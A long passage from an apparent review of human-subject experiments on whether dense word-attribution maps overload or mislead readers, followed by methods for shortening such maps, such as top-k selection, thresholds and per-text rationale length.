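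People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without coefficients. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw coefficients corrected the model's overestimate less than people who did not. On the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups' corrections did not differ significantly in size, although a later analysis found that people who saw coefficients ended up further from the true price.

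| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Smaller corrections on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | Same result |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | Two-feature model only, and half the participants got a warning | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant effect with it |

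Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons why the effect disappeared in the third experiment. The first was information overload: the coefficients may have kept people from noticing the odd layout. The second was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. In the first two experiments, participants set their own price while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients could guess its overestimate well, so their anchor was too high. In the third experiment, participants saw their own earlier estimate instead.

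The fourth experiment removed this source of anchoring by dropping the guessing step. Half the participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't see the message, those shown the coefficients again stayed closer to the model's overestimates than those who weren't. This difference was not significant among participants who saw the message.

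Distraction fits this result better than overload does, although the researchers describe it as consistent with overload. The fourth experiment showed people only two coefficients, far fewer than the seven or so items Miller thought people could hold in mind. If overload were the cause, eight coefficients should also have interfered more than two. But the number of features did not seem to have a strong effect on error correction, which is why the researchers dropped the eight-feature model from this experiment.

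The message also asked participants to account for the unusual layout in their predictions, which may have prompted them to lower their estimates whether or not they had already noticed it. The preregistered hypotheses compared visible and hidden coefficients separately for people with and without the message. This is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the message reduced the gap.

Another result looks more like overload. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, followed those predictions least closely, and made the largest errors in their own estimates on ordinary apartments. They did worse even than people who saw no coefficients. The researchers had not planned this analysis before they saw the data, but the pattern appeared in both experiments.

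People may have followed the eight-feature model less because one of its coefficients seemed wrong, rather than because it had too many. The model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which corrected for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that this may have looked like a mistake.

### From eight coefficients to hundreds of coloured words

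These experiments do support the warning that showing people how a model reached its output doesn't guarantee that they will notice its errors, and can make them less likely to. Token maps probably carry the same risk. A reader who focuses on the highlighted words in a sarcastic review may pay less attention to its tone, which no single word expresses.

The finding about guessing predictions is harder to apply to maps. People can use a coefficient to predict the price of the next apartment because it holds for every apartment. A map's score of +2.3 for "superb" applies only to one review, and the same word may score differently in another, so the map helps a reader much less in predicting how the model will label a new text.

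A token map also takes less arithmetic to read. To work out a prediction from eight coefficients, a person has to multiply each by the apartment's value for that feature and add the results. A token map already shows the contributions, so at most the reader has to add them. The colours also sit on words that the reader has to read anyway. Two hundred coloured words may therefore be easier to take in than 200 coefficients, but we can't tell from the apartment experiments whether they are easier than eight coefficients.

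### Longer rules take longer to use

Lage and colleagues tested the effect of an explanation's length more directly. They wrote sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. A rule might recommend vegetables or dairy for an alien that is grumpy on a rainy day. Each set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line recommended 2 or 5 kinds of food or medicine.

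Participants chose a recommendation that fitted the rules, checked one the researchers supplied, or decided whether a change in the facts would make a recommendation right or wrong. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the results of 367, of whom 128 took part in the two experiments on length.

Each extra line in a rule set added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, so ten lines took roughly eight or nine seconds longer than two. The paper is inconsistent about whether the evidence for this slowdown is stronger for recipes or medicines. According to the text, the effect was significant only for recipes, but the table gives a smaller p-value for medicines. In both domains, people rated longer rule sets as significantly harder to use. Length had no significant effect on accuracy.

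New concepts slowed people down more than extra lines did. Each new concept, a combination of conditions that the rules used repeatedly, added about six seconds. People also took longer when the researchers named each concept and defined it on a separate line than when they wrote out its conditions in every rule. People used fewer, longer lines more quickly than more, simpler ones, so the number of lines is a poor guide to how hard an explanation is.

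*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier report from the same project, also found that more complex explanations took people longer to use and satisfied them less, but had little effect on their accuracy.

These results show longer response times but not overload in the sense of worse performance. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, and they suggest that this turned any difficulty into longer response times. They also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, more than half the recruits. Many of those people were probably clicking through for the payment, but long explanations may have overloaded some of them. A content moderator with a fixed 30 seconds per message might also make more errors if the explanation took nine seconds longer to read.

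### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent test of the effect of the number of weights is *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), an experiment with 340 people. Participants predicted how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms from six measurements. They learned about the AI from a list of weights, a decision tree or a mixture of the two. The list had either three or six non-zero weights, and the tree had two or three levels.

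The more complex version made no significant difference to how well people could predict the AI's output or change one measurement to make the AI give the other answer. This counts against the idea that any increase in the number of weights harms readers. But three and six weights are both within Miller's limit, so the experiment doesn't rule out overload at 50 or 200.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also asked 24 students to think aloud while using the explanations. Some ignored small weights. One dismissed two small contributions to a wine's score, and another looked mainly at a mushroom's height and width. Others paid attention to whether a weight was positive or negative and judged the rest by eye. These readers did not try to use all the weights, although the overload argument assumes that readers do. Their shortcut is risky when the total is close to the boundary between two labels, and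 one student found those cases hard to decide.

The researchers then built a computer model of such a reader. It selects the strategy with the highest value, defined as the chance of matching the AI's answer minus a penalty for the time taken.

value = chance of a correct answer − γ × time in seconds

The number γ is the penalty for each second the reader spends. In the computer model, reading a number takes one second and a mental calculation takes two. If γ is 0.01, using one more weight adds a penalty of 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than three percentage points. When the researchers increased γ, the simulated reader used fewer measurements and became less accurate. A reader like this would stop before becoming overloaded, and any errors would come from the weights it skipped.

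Other recent studies provide less evidence about density because they change something else. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed help in making diagnoses from breast ultrasound images. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw the AI's diagnosis, its probabilities, the suspected location of the tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence. The researchers report that some of these features increased stress. But the clinicians went through the stages in a fixed order, so tiredness may explain part of the increase, and practice may have hidden some of it.

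Adding explanations can even lower reported workload. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested 213 people on tasks that used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings with few trials. Average mental demand fell from 64.1 to 59.4 with explanations written as rules, and from 66.0 to 59.6 with charts. Overall workload did not differ significantly between formats. The experiment compared formats, not amounts of information. Participants also saw the explanations only after a first round without them, so practice may have made the task feel easier.

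*Connecting the Dots* (2026) added 116 highlighted phrases to a research paper and found no significant difference in any part of the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. Its equivalence tests did not show that the workloads were the same either, so the highlights may still have added to the workload.

In their loan study, Cau and Spano compared different kinds of explanation, including a bar chart showing the Shapley value of each of the applicant's eleven attributes. People who saw the chart were not significantly more accurate than the other groups. No group saw a shorter chart, so the study doesn't show whether eleven bars were too many. It also shows that people's ratings of an explanation can be a poor guide to how well they use it. Participants rated counterfactuals, which list changes that would have reversed the decision, as harder to understand than the bar chart, but an exploratory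 analysis found that counterfactuals improved accuracy.

Some interfaces show only a few scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) limits every chart to the four features with the largest Shapley values. This keeps comparisons between methods fair, but the effect of showing more or fewer features remains untested.

There is also evidence that more explanation can help. In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) gave machine-learning experts predictions about kidney injury with a single explanation, then added others that showed different aspects of the model. The experts' performance and confidence increased, though part of the gain may have come from spending longer on each case. Experts may also cope better than ordinary readers, and several complementary explanations differ from one map with many small weights. Still, the result contradicts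 a general rule that more information leads to worse decisions.

### Misreading colours in short sentences

People can misread even a map that is too small to overload them. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, each at most 11 tokens long and overlaid with a map in shades of red. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, giving 7,500 ratings. The maps' scores were random and differed between workers, so the researchers could separate the effect of the colour from that of the word.

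They analysed the ratings with a statistical model that adds up a separate curve for each possible influence.

perceived importance = f₁(colour strength) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + …

The model also allows for differences between workers and between sentences. If people judged importance only by colour, every curve except the first would be flat.

Colour strength had by far the largest effect on how important people rated a word, so they understood the basic idea of the map. But several other factors also affected the ratings. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. At the same colour strength, words in shorter sentences got higher ratings, as did words that expressed strong feelings. People also rated a word lower when other words in the sentence were darker, and ratings increased as the experiment went on.

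The workers' comments explain some of these effects. One worker gave a full stop a low rating, even though the map showed it in red, because it seemed an unlikely reason for the model's decision. This reader would have misread a faithful map of a classifier that relies on full stops. Others treated a very pale colour as different in kind from no colour, although the scores differed only slightly. That could matter for dense maps, where many words are faintly tinted.

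The random scores might have encouraged people to rely on their own opinions, because the maps often made no sense. Schuff and colleagues therefore repeated the test with integrated gradients from a real sentiment classifier. Word length still affected the ratings, as it did in a German study where 25 people rated words for a fact-checking model. Most of the other effects were less consistent. The German ratings depended on sentence length but not on how a word's colour ranked within its sentence, while the integrated-gradients ratings showed the reverse.

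The word-length effect is probably visual, since a longer word has a larger coloured area. Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with a bar above each word, whose size did not depend on the word's length. This removed the word-length effect, but most of the others remained.

They also tried adjusting the colours to cancel the errors that their statistical model predicted. Ratings then stayed steady throughout the experiment, but a different word-length error appeared. Bars are the simpler solution to the word-length problem, although the reader has to look back and forth between the bars and the text.

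### Neighbouring words

The colour of one word can also change how people read the next. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the rating task with Wikipedia sentences and a fact-checking model. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores, and word length again had an effect in both groups.

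The researchers distinguished neighbours that form a phrase with the rated word, such as "New" and "York", from unrelated neighbours. With random scores, a moderately coloured word seemed more important if the word to its left was darker and belonged to the same phrase. They call this assimilation, because the rating moves towards the neighbour's. A darker unrelated neighbour made the word seem less important, which they call contrast.

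How neighbouring words affected ratings depended on the scores. With SHAP, the word to the right within a phrase affected ratings, and the effect could be assimilation or contrast depending on the rated word's own colour. Some of the effects with random scores were barely statistically significant. The evidence that neighbouring words affect ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rule about how they do so.

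Assimilation may be a reasonable response to a map that splits a phrase into words. If "New" is dark and "York" is pale, a reader may sensibly conclude that the model used the whole name. But the map scores each word separately, so the reader misreads the score for "York".

Neighbour effects also complicate any comparison between dense and sparse maps. Removing the weak colours changes the colouring around the words that stay coloured, so people may rate those words differently even though their scores are the same. A difference in performance between the two maps could then come from misreading as well as overload. Asking participants to rate a few single words as well as make a decision would help separate these two causes.

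## Experiments with highlighted text

A direct test of the overload argument would show some people more of a map's weights than others, keeping the classifier, text and map the same, and compare how well they decide. Most experiments with highlighted text make other comparisons, such as coloured words with plain text or useful highlights with misleading ones. They still show how people use coloured text and where they go wrong.

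### Coloured words compared with plain text

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, tested a tool called the E-meter, which rates the mood of a text as a person types it. Its linear model gives a fixed weight to each of 600 words. The ratings were not very accurate, with an average error of about 16 points on a scale of 0 to 100. One version showed only a meter, which filled and turned green for positive text or emptied and turned red for negative text. The other version also coloured every word that the model scored, from green to red.

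Springer and Whittaker recruited 100 people online and excluded 26 because of their answers to open questions. The remaining 74 first watched animations of both versions of the tool, and expected the one with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. They then used both versions, half of them starting with each, and each time wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience from the past week. Afterwards, 37 people preferred each version.

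Thirteen of those who preferred the plain meter said the coloured words distracted them, but the NASA-TLX workload ratings were almost the same for the two versions (p = .95). The questionnaire covered the whole task, and writing 100 words about an emotional experience may have taken so much effort that the colours added little to the total. Springer and Whittaker suggest that a more sensitive measure, taken during the writing, might have shown a difference.

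Participants preferred the meter partly because the coloured words were distracting and partly because they exposed the model's mistakes. One participant had expressed their most negative thought with the word "isolated", which the model marked as unimportant. About a quarter of those who chose the meter believed it took the whole text into account, although both versions used the same word-by-word model. They liked the meter partly because it hid how simple the model was, so their preference is weak evidence that the coloured version overloaded them.

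Springer and Whittaker then interviewed twelve students as they used the tool and analysed ten of the recordings. Some students complained that too many words were coloured. One wanted the tool to highlight only "big emotionally heavy words", and another thought that the colours between the important words made the display more complicated. Several also objected to the slightly negative colour of "I", which they took for an error, although earlier research had linked frequent use of "I" to low mood.

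Four students thought the meter contradicted the colours. They expected it to show the ratio of green words to red ones, and one pointed out that a paragraph with more green words had a slightly negative rating. In the model, a single strong word such as "angry" can cancel several mildly positive ones. The same student later worked out from the word "upset" that some words counted more than others.

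A reader who counts coloured words gives faint and dark ones equal weight, so extra faint words could mislead this reader even without being overwhelming. But the experiment only compared colouring every scored word with colouring none, so it can't show whether colouring half of them would have been better. The participants were also writing their own texts rather than classifying someone else's.

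Hwang, Kambhamettu and colleagues (2026) compared highlighted and plain text in *Surfacing Structure in Documents through AI-Generated Cross-Modal Links*. This is the experiment with 116 highlighted phrases mentioned earlier. Eighteen students had 25 minutes to read a research paper and answer ten questions about it, with the paper open. Nine read a plain version. The other nine could click on the highlighted phrases and on points in the figures, about seven per figure, to open a side panel with explanations and related passages. The experiment found no significant difference in workload between the two groups.

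The students with the extra features gave more complete and accurate answers. With nine people in each group, the study could probably have detected only a very large difference in workload ratings. A language model had chosen the highlighted phrases because they referred to parts of the figures, whereas an attribution map highlights words that affected a classifier's decision.

The phrases may not have contributed much to the better answers either. Most of the questions were about figures, and all eight students who rated the features found the points on the figures useful or very useful. Only three said the same of the highlighted phrases in the main text. Hwang and colleagues had removed some of the points before this experiment because a few readers of an earlier version found crowded figures overwhelming.

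### Ten per cent of the text, as words or sentences

Jacovi and colleagues question whether maps should keep showing importance word by word, because the colours of neighbouring words affect how people read each score. Zafar and colleagues tested sentences as an alternative. They asked crowdworkers to label IMDB reviews as positive or negative, and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. One group saw plain text, another saw highlighted words, and the third saw highlighted sentences. The researchers highlighted the words or sentences with the highest importance scores for a BERT classifier's prediction until they had coloured 10% of the text.

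In an average IMDB review, 10% is about 23 words, which could be scattered individually or form roughly one sentence. The two displays therefore coloured about the same share of the text but differed greatly in how many separate stretches they highlighted.

| Display | IMDB accuracy | IMDB time (seconds) | Wikipedia accuracy | Wikipedia time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.87 | 2,111 | 0.62 | 2,292 |
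| Words | 0.80 | 2,084 | 0.61 | 3,134 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 2,104 | 0.65 | 2,047 |

The times are aggregates, not times for single texts. Accuracy is the share of answers that matched the true label.

Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentences are significantly more effective than words, but their tests of accuracy don't support this. They lowered the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.017 because they made several comparisons. The difference between words and sentences had a p-value of 0.03 on IMDB and 0.10 on Wikipedia, both above the threshold.

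They also combined accuracy and time into one rate, the bits of correct information a worker supplied per second. On Wikipedia, the rate averaged 0.0018 with sentences and 0.0007 with words. The gap is large, but the standard deviations were 0.0017 and 0.0012, the first about as large as its average and the second larger.

The experiment may have been too small to settle the question, with about 700 judgements for each kind of highlight on IMDB. If the true accuracies were 80% and 84%, a study would need about 1,440 independent judgements per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, even at the usual threshold of 0.05. The judgements were probably not independent, since each worker seems to have labelled many texts.

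The IMDB results give better evidence that highlighting words can lower readers' accuracy. Accuracy differed significantly across the three groups (p = 0.001), and the largest difference was between readers who saw highlighted words and those who saw no highlights, who scored seven points higher. Wrong predictions are unlikely to explain this, because the classifier was almost always right.

Distraction is a more likely explanation than overload. Nine-tenths of each review was not highlighted, and people did not take longer with the highlights than without them. They may have relied on the highlighted words and read the rest less carefully. In the Wikipedia experiment, highlighted words seem more likely to have added effort, since they increased the time by more than a third without improving accuracy. But the times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,645 seconds in the group that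 saw highlighted words.

Even if highlighting whole sentences worked clearly better than highlighting the top-scoring words, that would not show that scattered colour is the problem, because the two methods also highlight different words. A highlighted sentence might include the "not" before "funny", for example, while the word map highlights only "funny".

### The same scores in different displays

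*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) kept the coloured words the same and changed only their shades. Participants had to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones written by paid workers. A linear classifier got 87% right, while people without help got 51.1%, no better than guessing.

In each review, Lai and Tan coloured the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier. One group of 80 people saw all ten in the same colour, and another 80 saw them in shades of blue, darker for larger weights. Neither group saw the predicted label, and the colours did not show which label a word counted towards. Both groups did slightly better than people without highlights, and the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.335). Lai and Tan had expected the shades to help more, because graded highlighting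 had helped people in visual search tasks.

This comes close to a test of how evenly a display spreads its weight. Ten words in the same colour have an effective number of 10. If the shades fell in equal steps from 10 to 1, the effective number would be about 8.6. The difference is small, however, and both groups saw exactly ten coloured words.

The task was also so difficult that people could hardly use either display. Lai and Tan suspect that much of the small improvement came from the training examples. One of these was a fake review with "my" highlighted many times, and a participant reported looking for "my" and "I" in later reviews. Without such an example, people could learn from a highlight only that a word mattered, not whether it indicated a fake review.

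Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) compared more varied displays in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type, such as systematic review or randomised trial, with help from XLNet, a transformer. Three versions of the tool showed the attention weights from the model's last layer, either as background colour, as darker and lighter text, or as a bar under each word. A fourth version showed plain text. The experts then filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, on which lower scores mean less demand, effort or frustration.

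| Display | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 49.7 | 27.8 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
| Text brightness | 49.1 | 54.3 | 43.3 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 |

Background colour scored lowest for mental demand and effort, below even plain text, while bars caused the most frustration. Only five people took part, and the standard deviations ranged from about 16 to 31 points, so one or two experts with strong preferences could have produced these differences.

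The experts did not find any of the displays very helpful. For systematic reviews, they rated the highlighted words 2.58 out of 5 with background colour and 1.75 with bars, but they rated the model's predicted probability above 4 for every type of article. The attention weights may have been part of the problem, since attention in the last layer is often a poor guide to which words a classifier used.

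Carvallo and colleagues measured how useful the displays seemed, not whether the experts classified more articles correctly, and the two can differ. In Schuff and colleagues' experiments, bars removed the error caused by word length, so a display that people dislike may still be easier to read correctly. Because all three of Carvallo and colleagues' displays showed the same kind of weights, their results also suggest that a map's visual form can change its workload ratings even when its density stays the same.

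### Useful and misleading highlights

Highlights can save time if they point to the right passage. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, asked crowd workers to judge whether research abstracts described a study of older adults, whether abstracts described technology for online social interaction, and whether Amazon reviews were about books. Other workers had highlighted the passages that supported their own answers to these questions. Two researchers then judged which highlights were useful.

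In the main experiment, 1,337 people saw documents either without highlights or with highlights that were useful in none, a third, two-thirds or all of the documents, depending on the group. Useful highlights never raised accuracy significantly above that of people who saw no highlights. Median accuracy stayed at 0.67 for the technology question and 0.94 for the book question. It rose from 0.67 to 0.78 for the question about older adults, but not significantly.

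Bad highlights lowered accuracy on the book question. The group for whom a third of the highlights were useful did worse than every other group, including the one that saw only bad highlights. People who saw only bad highlights also decided faster than those who saw a few good ones. Ramírez and colleagues think these people learned to ignore the colours and look elsewhere in the text. If so, highlights that are sometimes useful are harder to dismiss than highlights that never are.

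Highlighting saved the most time in a follow-up with long abstracts, in which 83% of the highlights were useful. With six abstracts on a page, it cut the median time per decision by 44%, from 23.4 seconds to 13.1. With three on a page but twice as many pages, it cut the median by 34%. Median accuracy was 0.67 with and without highlights.

The 44% figure comes from only 76 people, who were not a random sample of those who started. Of the people assigned to the six-abstract pages, 23% went on to do the task when the text was plain, compared with 41% when it had highlights. Ramírez and colleagues take this as a sign that highlights made the work look easier. The gap also means that the people who stayed without highlights may have been unusually committed, and perhaps slower because they read more carefully.

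In an experiment with 1,035 people, highlights chosen by computer programs did not raise accuracy. Two of the programs summarise texts and the third answers questions. Between 18% and 62% of their highlights were useful, depending on the program and the question. The question-answering program also highlighted something when the text contained no answer, which sometimes misled people.

None of these highlights came from an attribution map. Ramírez and colleagues called a highlight useful if it could help a person reach the right answer, whereas a faithful map shows what the classifier used, even if that was irrelevant. A faithful map of a bad decision would therefore often count as a bad highlight in this experiment. Such a map might make people worse at labelling, but they would need it to check the classifier.

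### Colours that make people follow the classifier

Lai and Tan also tested highlights together with the predicted label. Accuracy on the hotel reviews was 61.9% when people saw only the label and 72.5% when they also saw the ten words in shades of blue. Most of the gain could have come from people following the classifier more often, so it is not strong evidence that the map helped them judge the reviews.

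With the map, people gave the same answer as the classifier on 78.7% of the reviews. The classifier was right 87% of the time, so if people had chosen at random when to follow it, they would have been right on 87% of the reviews where they agreed with it and on 13% of the rest.

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

If people had followed the classifier at random, their accuracy would have been 71.2%, slightly below the actual 72.5%. People with the map followed correct predictions a little more often than wrong ones, but the difference was not significant.

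People also agreed with the classifier more often when they saw a map of randomly chosen words than when they saw the label alone. They agreed on 73.4% of the reviews, less than with the real map, so the real weights had some effect of their own.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed the advantage of just following the classifier. For reviews of beers and books, they selected 50 texts on which the classifier was right 84% of the time, about as often as people working alone. They paid a bonus to anyone who scored above 90%, which nobody could reach by accepting all of the classifier's labels. About 100 people took part in each group.

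On the beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate. With the classifier's label and its stated confidence, they reached 89%, better than either the people or the classifier alone. Adding LIME highlights for the predicted class gave 88%, not a significant change. The highlights raised people's accuracy when the classifier was right and lowered it when the classifier was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The evidence for the lower accuracy comes from only 8 of the 50 reviews, the ones the classifier got wrong.

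Bansal and colleagues also varied how much they highlighted. One group saw only the words that supported the predicted class, while another also saw the words for the opposite class in a second colour. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on the beer reviews (p = .40) or the book reviews (p = .42). It also did not differ significantly on a third task, with questions from a law school admission test (p = .68), but the explanations there were written sentences instead of coloured words.

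Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing less colour with more. But the extra highlighted words also gave people new information by showing evidence against the predicted label. If the second colour made the text harder to read but also helped people notice errors, the two effects could have cancelled out.

There is some evidence that highlighting words for both classes helps. In a pilot with 50 people per group, it seemed to make people less likely to accept wrong labels. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a review that opens with praise and ends badly. A reader who sees colour only on the praise may stop there, but a second colour on the ending gives them a reason to read on.

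Another comparison tested LIME's highlights, which were several short phrases, against a single convincing phrase per class chosen by one of the researchers. Both groups saw highlights for the second class only when the classifier was unsure. Accuracy again did not differ significantly (p = .19 for beer and .43 for books). This weakens the idea that several scattered phrases are much harder to use than one clear passage, although LIME selected the scattered phrases and a researcher selected the single ones, so the comparison did not test the number of phrases alone.

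### When readers see only part of the text

Shen and colleagues studied the opposite problem, that an explanation may be too short. Their model, LimitedInk, selects a fixed share of a review's words and classifies the review using only those. This selection, called a rationale, includes or excludes each word rather than giving it a graded weight. They trained five versions, which kept from 10% to 50% of the text and favoured continuous phrases over scattered words.

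They then chose 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly and showed 110 online workers only the selected words. Dots of random length filled the gaps, so people couldn't tell how long the review was. The workers guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. For comparison, they also judged randomly selected passages that covered the same share of the text. Nobody saw the same review twice, so they couldn't piece it together from different selections.

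When people saw 10% of a review, their accuracy was 0.61 with words the model selected and 0.63 with random words. With longer selections, they did better with the model's words. The table shows people's F1 scores, which combine the share of reviews in a class that they identified with how often they were right when they chose that class.

| Share shown | Negative, model's words | Negative, random words | Positive, model's words | Positive, random words |
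|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The benefit of adding more of the model's words began to level off at about 40% of the text. Shen and colleagues note that earlier rationales for the same reviews usually contained only 10% to 30% of the text, and conclude that the shortest rationale is not the best for people.

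Their statistical evidence is weaker than the pattern in the table. They report a significant difference between the model's words and random words (p = 0.02), but the test compares how often people answered "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right. Two groups could be equally accurate even if one answered "positive" more often.

The experiment also doesn't show that an attribution map should colour 40% of the words, because it hid the other words, which a map leaves readable. Suppose a model selects "life-affirming" from a review that says a film is not life-affirming. People who see only the selected word will probably guess that the review is positive. If they see a map that colours only "life-affirming", they can still read the "not".

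Shen and colleagues therefore tested the effect of too little text rather than too much colour. Zafar and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly found that removing the unimportant words made explanations much harder to understand. A map that colours five words in the full text might work well even if those five words would be useless on their own.

### No experiment on density alone

A brief search turned up no experiment that varied only the density of a real attribution map, though one may exist. Ramírez and colleagues came close with a pilot in which computer programs highlighted three sentences instead of one, but their main results cover only single-sentence highlights.

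The main experiment also included a display that looked more like a dense map. It combined the highlights of several workers and coloured each word that at least a third of them had marked, with a stronger colour for words that more of them had marked. On the book question, people decided faster with a single useful highlight than with this combined display. But the combined display could also include unhelpful passages, so the two displays differed in more than the amount of colour.

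Ramírez and colleagues found that the length of a highlight helped predict how people performed, but they had not assigned lengths at random. A long highlight may come from a document in which the answer is hard to find. *Crowdsourced dataset to study the generation and impact of text highlighting* describes the data they released, which contain 27,711 judgements from 1,851 workers. Other researchers could look there for signs that longer highlights slow people down, but only a new experiment could show that length was the cause.

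Some researchers use software in place of human readers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* tested whether one model could predict another's output from explanations of it. Explanations that showed how longer stretches of text work together gave the best predictions in 9 of 12 cases, and improved the F1 score by up to 7.9 points over no explanation. They also had lower complexity scores than explanations made of pairs of tokens, and the paper suggests this could make them easier for people to understand. This is still a guess, because people can skip faintly highlighted words or mistake a long word for an important one, and a language model doesn't.

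Hiding small weights reduces the number of coloured words but also removes information, and an experiment on density would have to account for both. If people did better with five coloured words than with a hundred, the other 95 might have overloaded them, or those weights might have been noise. To separate these explanations, researchers could show every group the same five words in dark colours. One group would see no other colours, another would see the real small weights as faint colours, and a third would see the same faint colours shuffled among the remaining words.

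An experiment could compare readers who see small weights as faint colours, readers who see those colours shuffled among the words, and readers who see no faint colours. If both groups with faint colours did worse than the group without them, the extra colour itself would be the likely cause. If only the group with shuffled colours did worse, the real small weights would be useful to readers. The texts would have to include some that the classifier got wrong, because otherwise people could score well by accepting every label. A time limit would also help, since people with unlimited time may slow down instead of making more mistakes.

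## Showing less: selecting, grouping and describing

A developer who finds a map too dense can colour fewer words, give a whole phrase a single score, or replace the colours with a sentence. Each option shortens the explanation by leaving out some of the information in the scores. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the reader needs the map for and whether the omitted information would have changed their mind.

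### Top-k and thresholds

The simplest way to shorten a map is to colour only the k highest-scoring words (top-k). Suppose a classifier labels the five-word review "Warm, witty, charming but overlong" as positive, with these scores for that class:

warm +0.9, witty +0.8, charming +0.7, but −0.1, overlong −0.6

A map that colours only the three highest-scoring words, "warm", "witty" and "charming", makes the review look entirely favourable, although "overlong" cancelled a quarter of the support. Ranking the words by absolute score doesn't help, because the same three come first.

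A threshold instead keeps every word whose score passes a fixed value, so the number of coloured words varies from text to text. A threshold of 0.5 keeps "overlong", which has a negative score, only if it is applied to absolute scores. If forty words each contribute 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 leaves the whole text blank, whereas top-k would colour a few of the forty arbitrarily.

*Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2023) uses coverage to measure how much of a map a shorter version retains. Coverage is the selected words' share of the total absolute weight, here 2.4/3.1, or 77%. Because coverage ignores signs, it doesn't show that the missing 23% contains all the evidence against the label.

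If the scores satisfy completeness, the software can add a line such as "2 words hidden, total −0.7". This tells the reader that there is evidence against the label, but not which words it comes from. Always colouring the strongest word for the label and the strongest word against it would also show that such evidence exists, but would mean colouring one extra word.

### Choosing a length for each text

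A fixed k or a fixed share of the text will be too short for some texts and too long for others. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) uses the classifier's output to set the length for each text. The method ranks the words with an ordinary attribution method and masks the top word, then the top two, and so on up to a limit N. After each step it measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those for the full text, and it keeps the length that moved them furthest.

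Suppose masking one word moves the output by 0.30, two words by 0.42 and three by 0.37. The method keeps two words because masking them moves the output most. The third word probably opposed the label, so masking it moved the output back toward its original value. On long texts, Chrysostomou and Aletras tested lengths in steps of 2% of the text, which made the search about seven times faster than adding one token at a time.

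They tried this with six attribution methods on film reviews, news articles, reading-comprehension questions and abstracts of medical trials. The average rationale shrank from 20% of the text to 15% or 16%, and from 10% to 7% on the medical abstracts. They tested both separate top-scoring words and single continuous stretches, which gives 48 comparisons with fixed-length rationales. Comprehensiveness, the effect of removing the rationale, stayed the same or rose in 38 of them. Sufficiency, how well the rationale supports the prediction on its own, fell in 42.

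The comprehensiveness result is less surprising, because the method picks the length at which removing the selected words changes the output most, and comprehensiveness measures nearly the same thing. Sufficiency is a more independent test. Most of the losses were modest, but they suggest that the trimmed words had contributed something to the prediction.

On the medical abstracts, the form of the rationale mattered more than its length. With a fixed length and the best attribution method for each form, a continuous passage scored 0.85 for sufficiency and 0.55 for comprehensiveness, on scales from 0 to 1, while separate words scored 0.43 and 0.80. This is probably because a continuous passage is more like normal text, while separate words cover more of the scattered evidence.

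Chrysostomou and Aletras also automatically selected one of the six attribution methods for each text. This raised comprehensiveness further, but the same shade could then mean different things in different reviews, because one review's colours might come from attention weights and the next review's from LIME.

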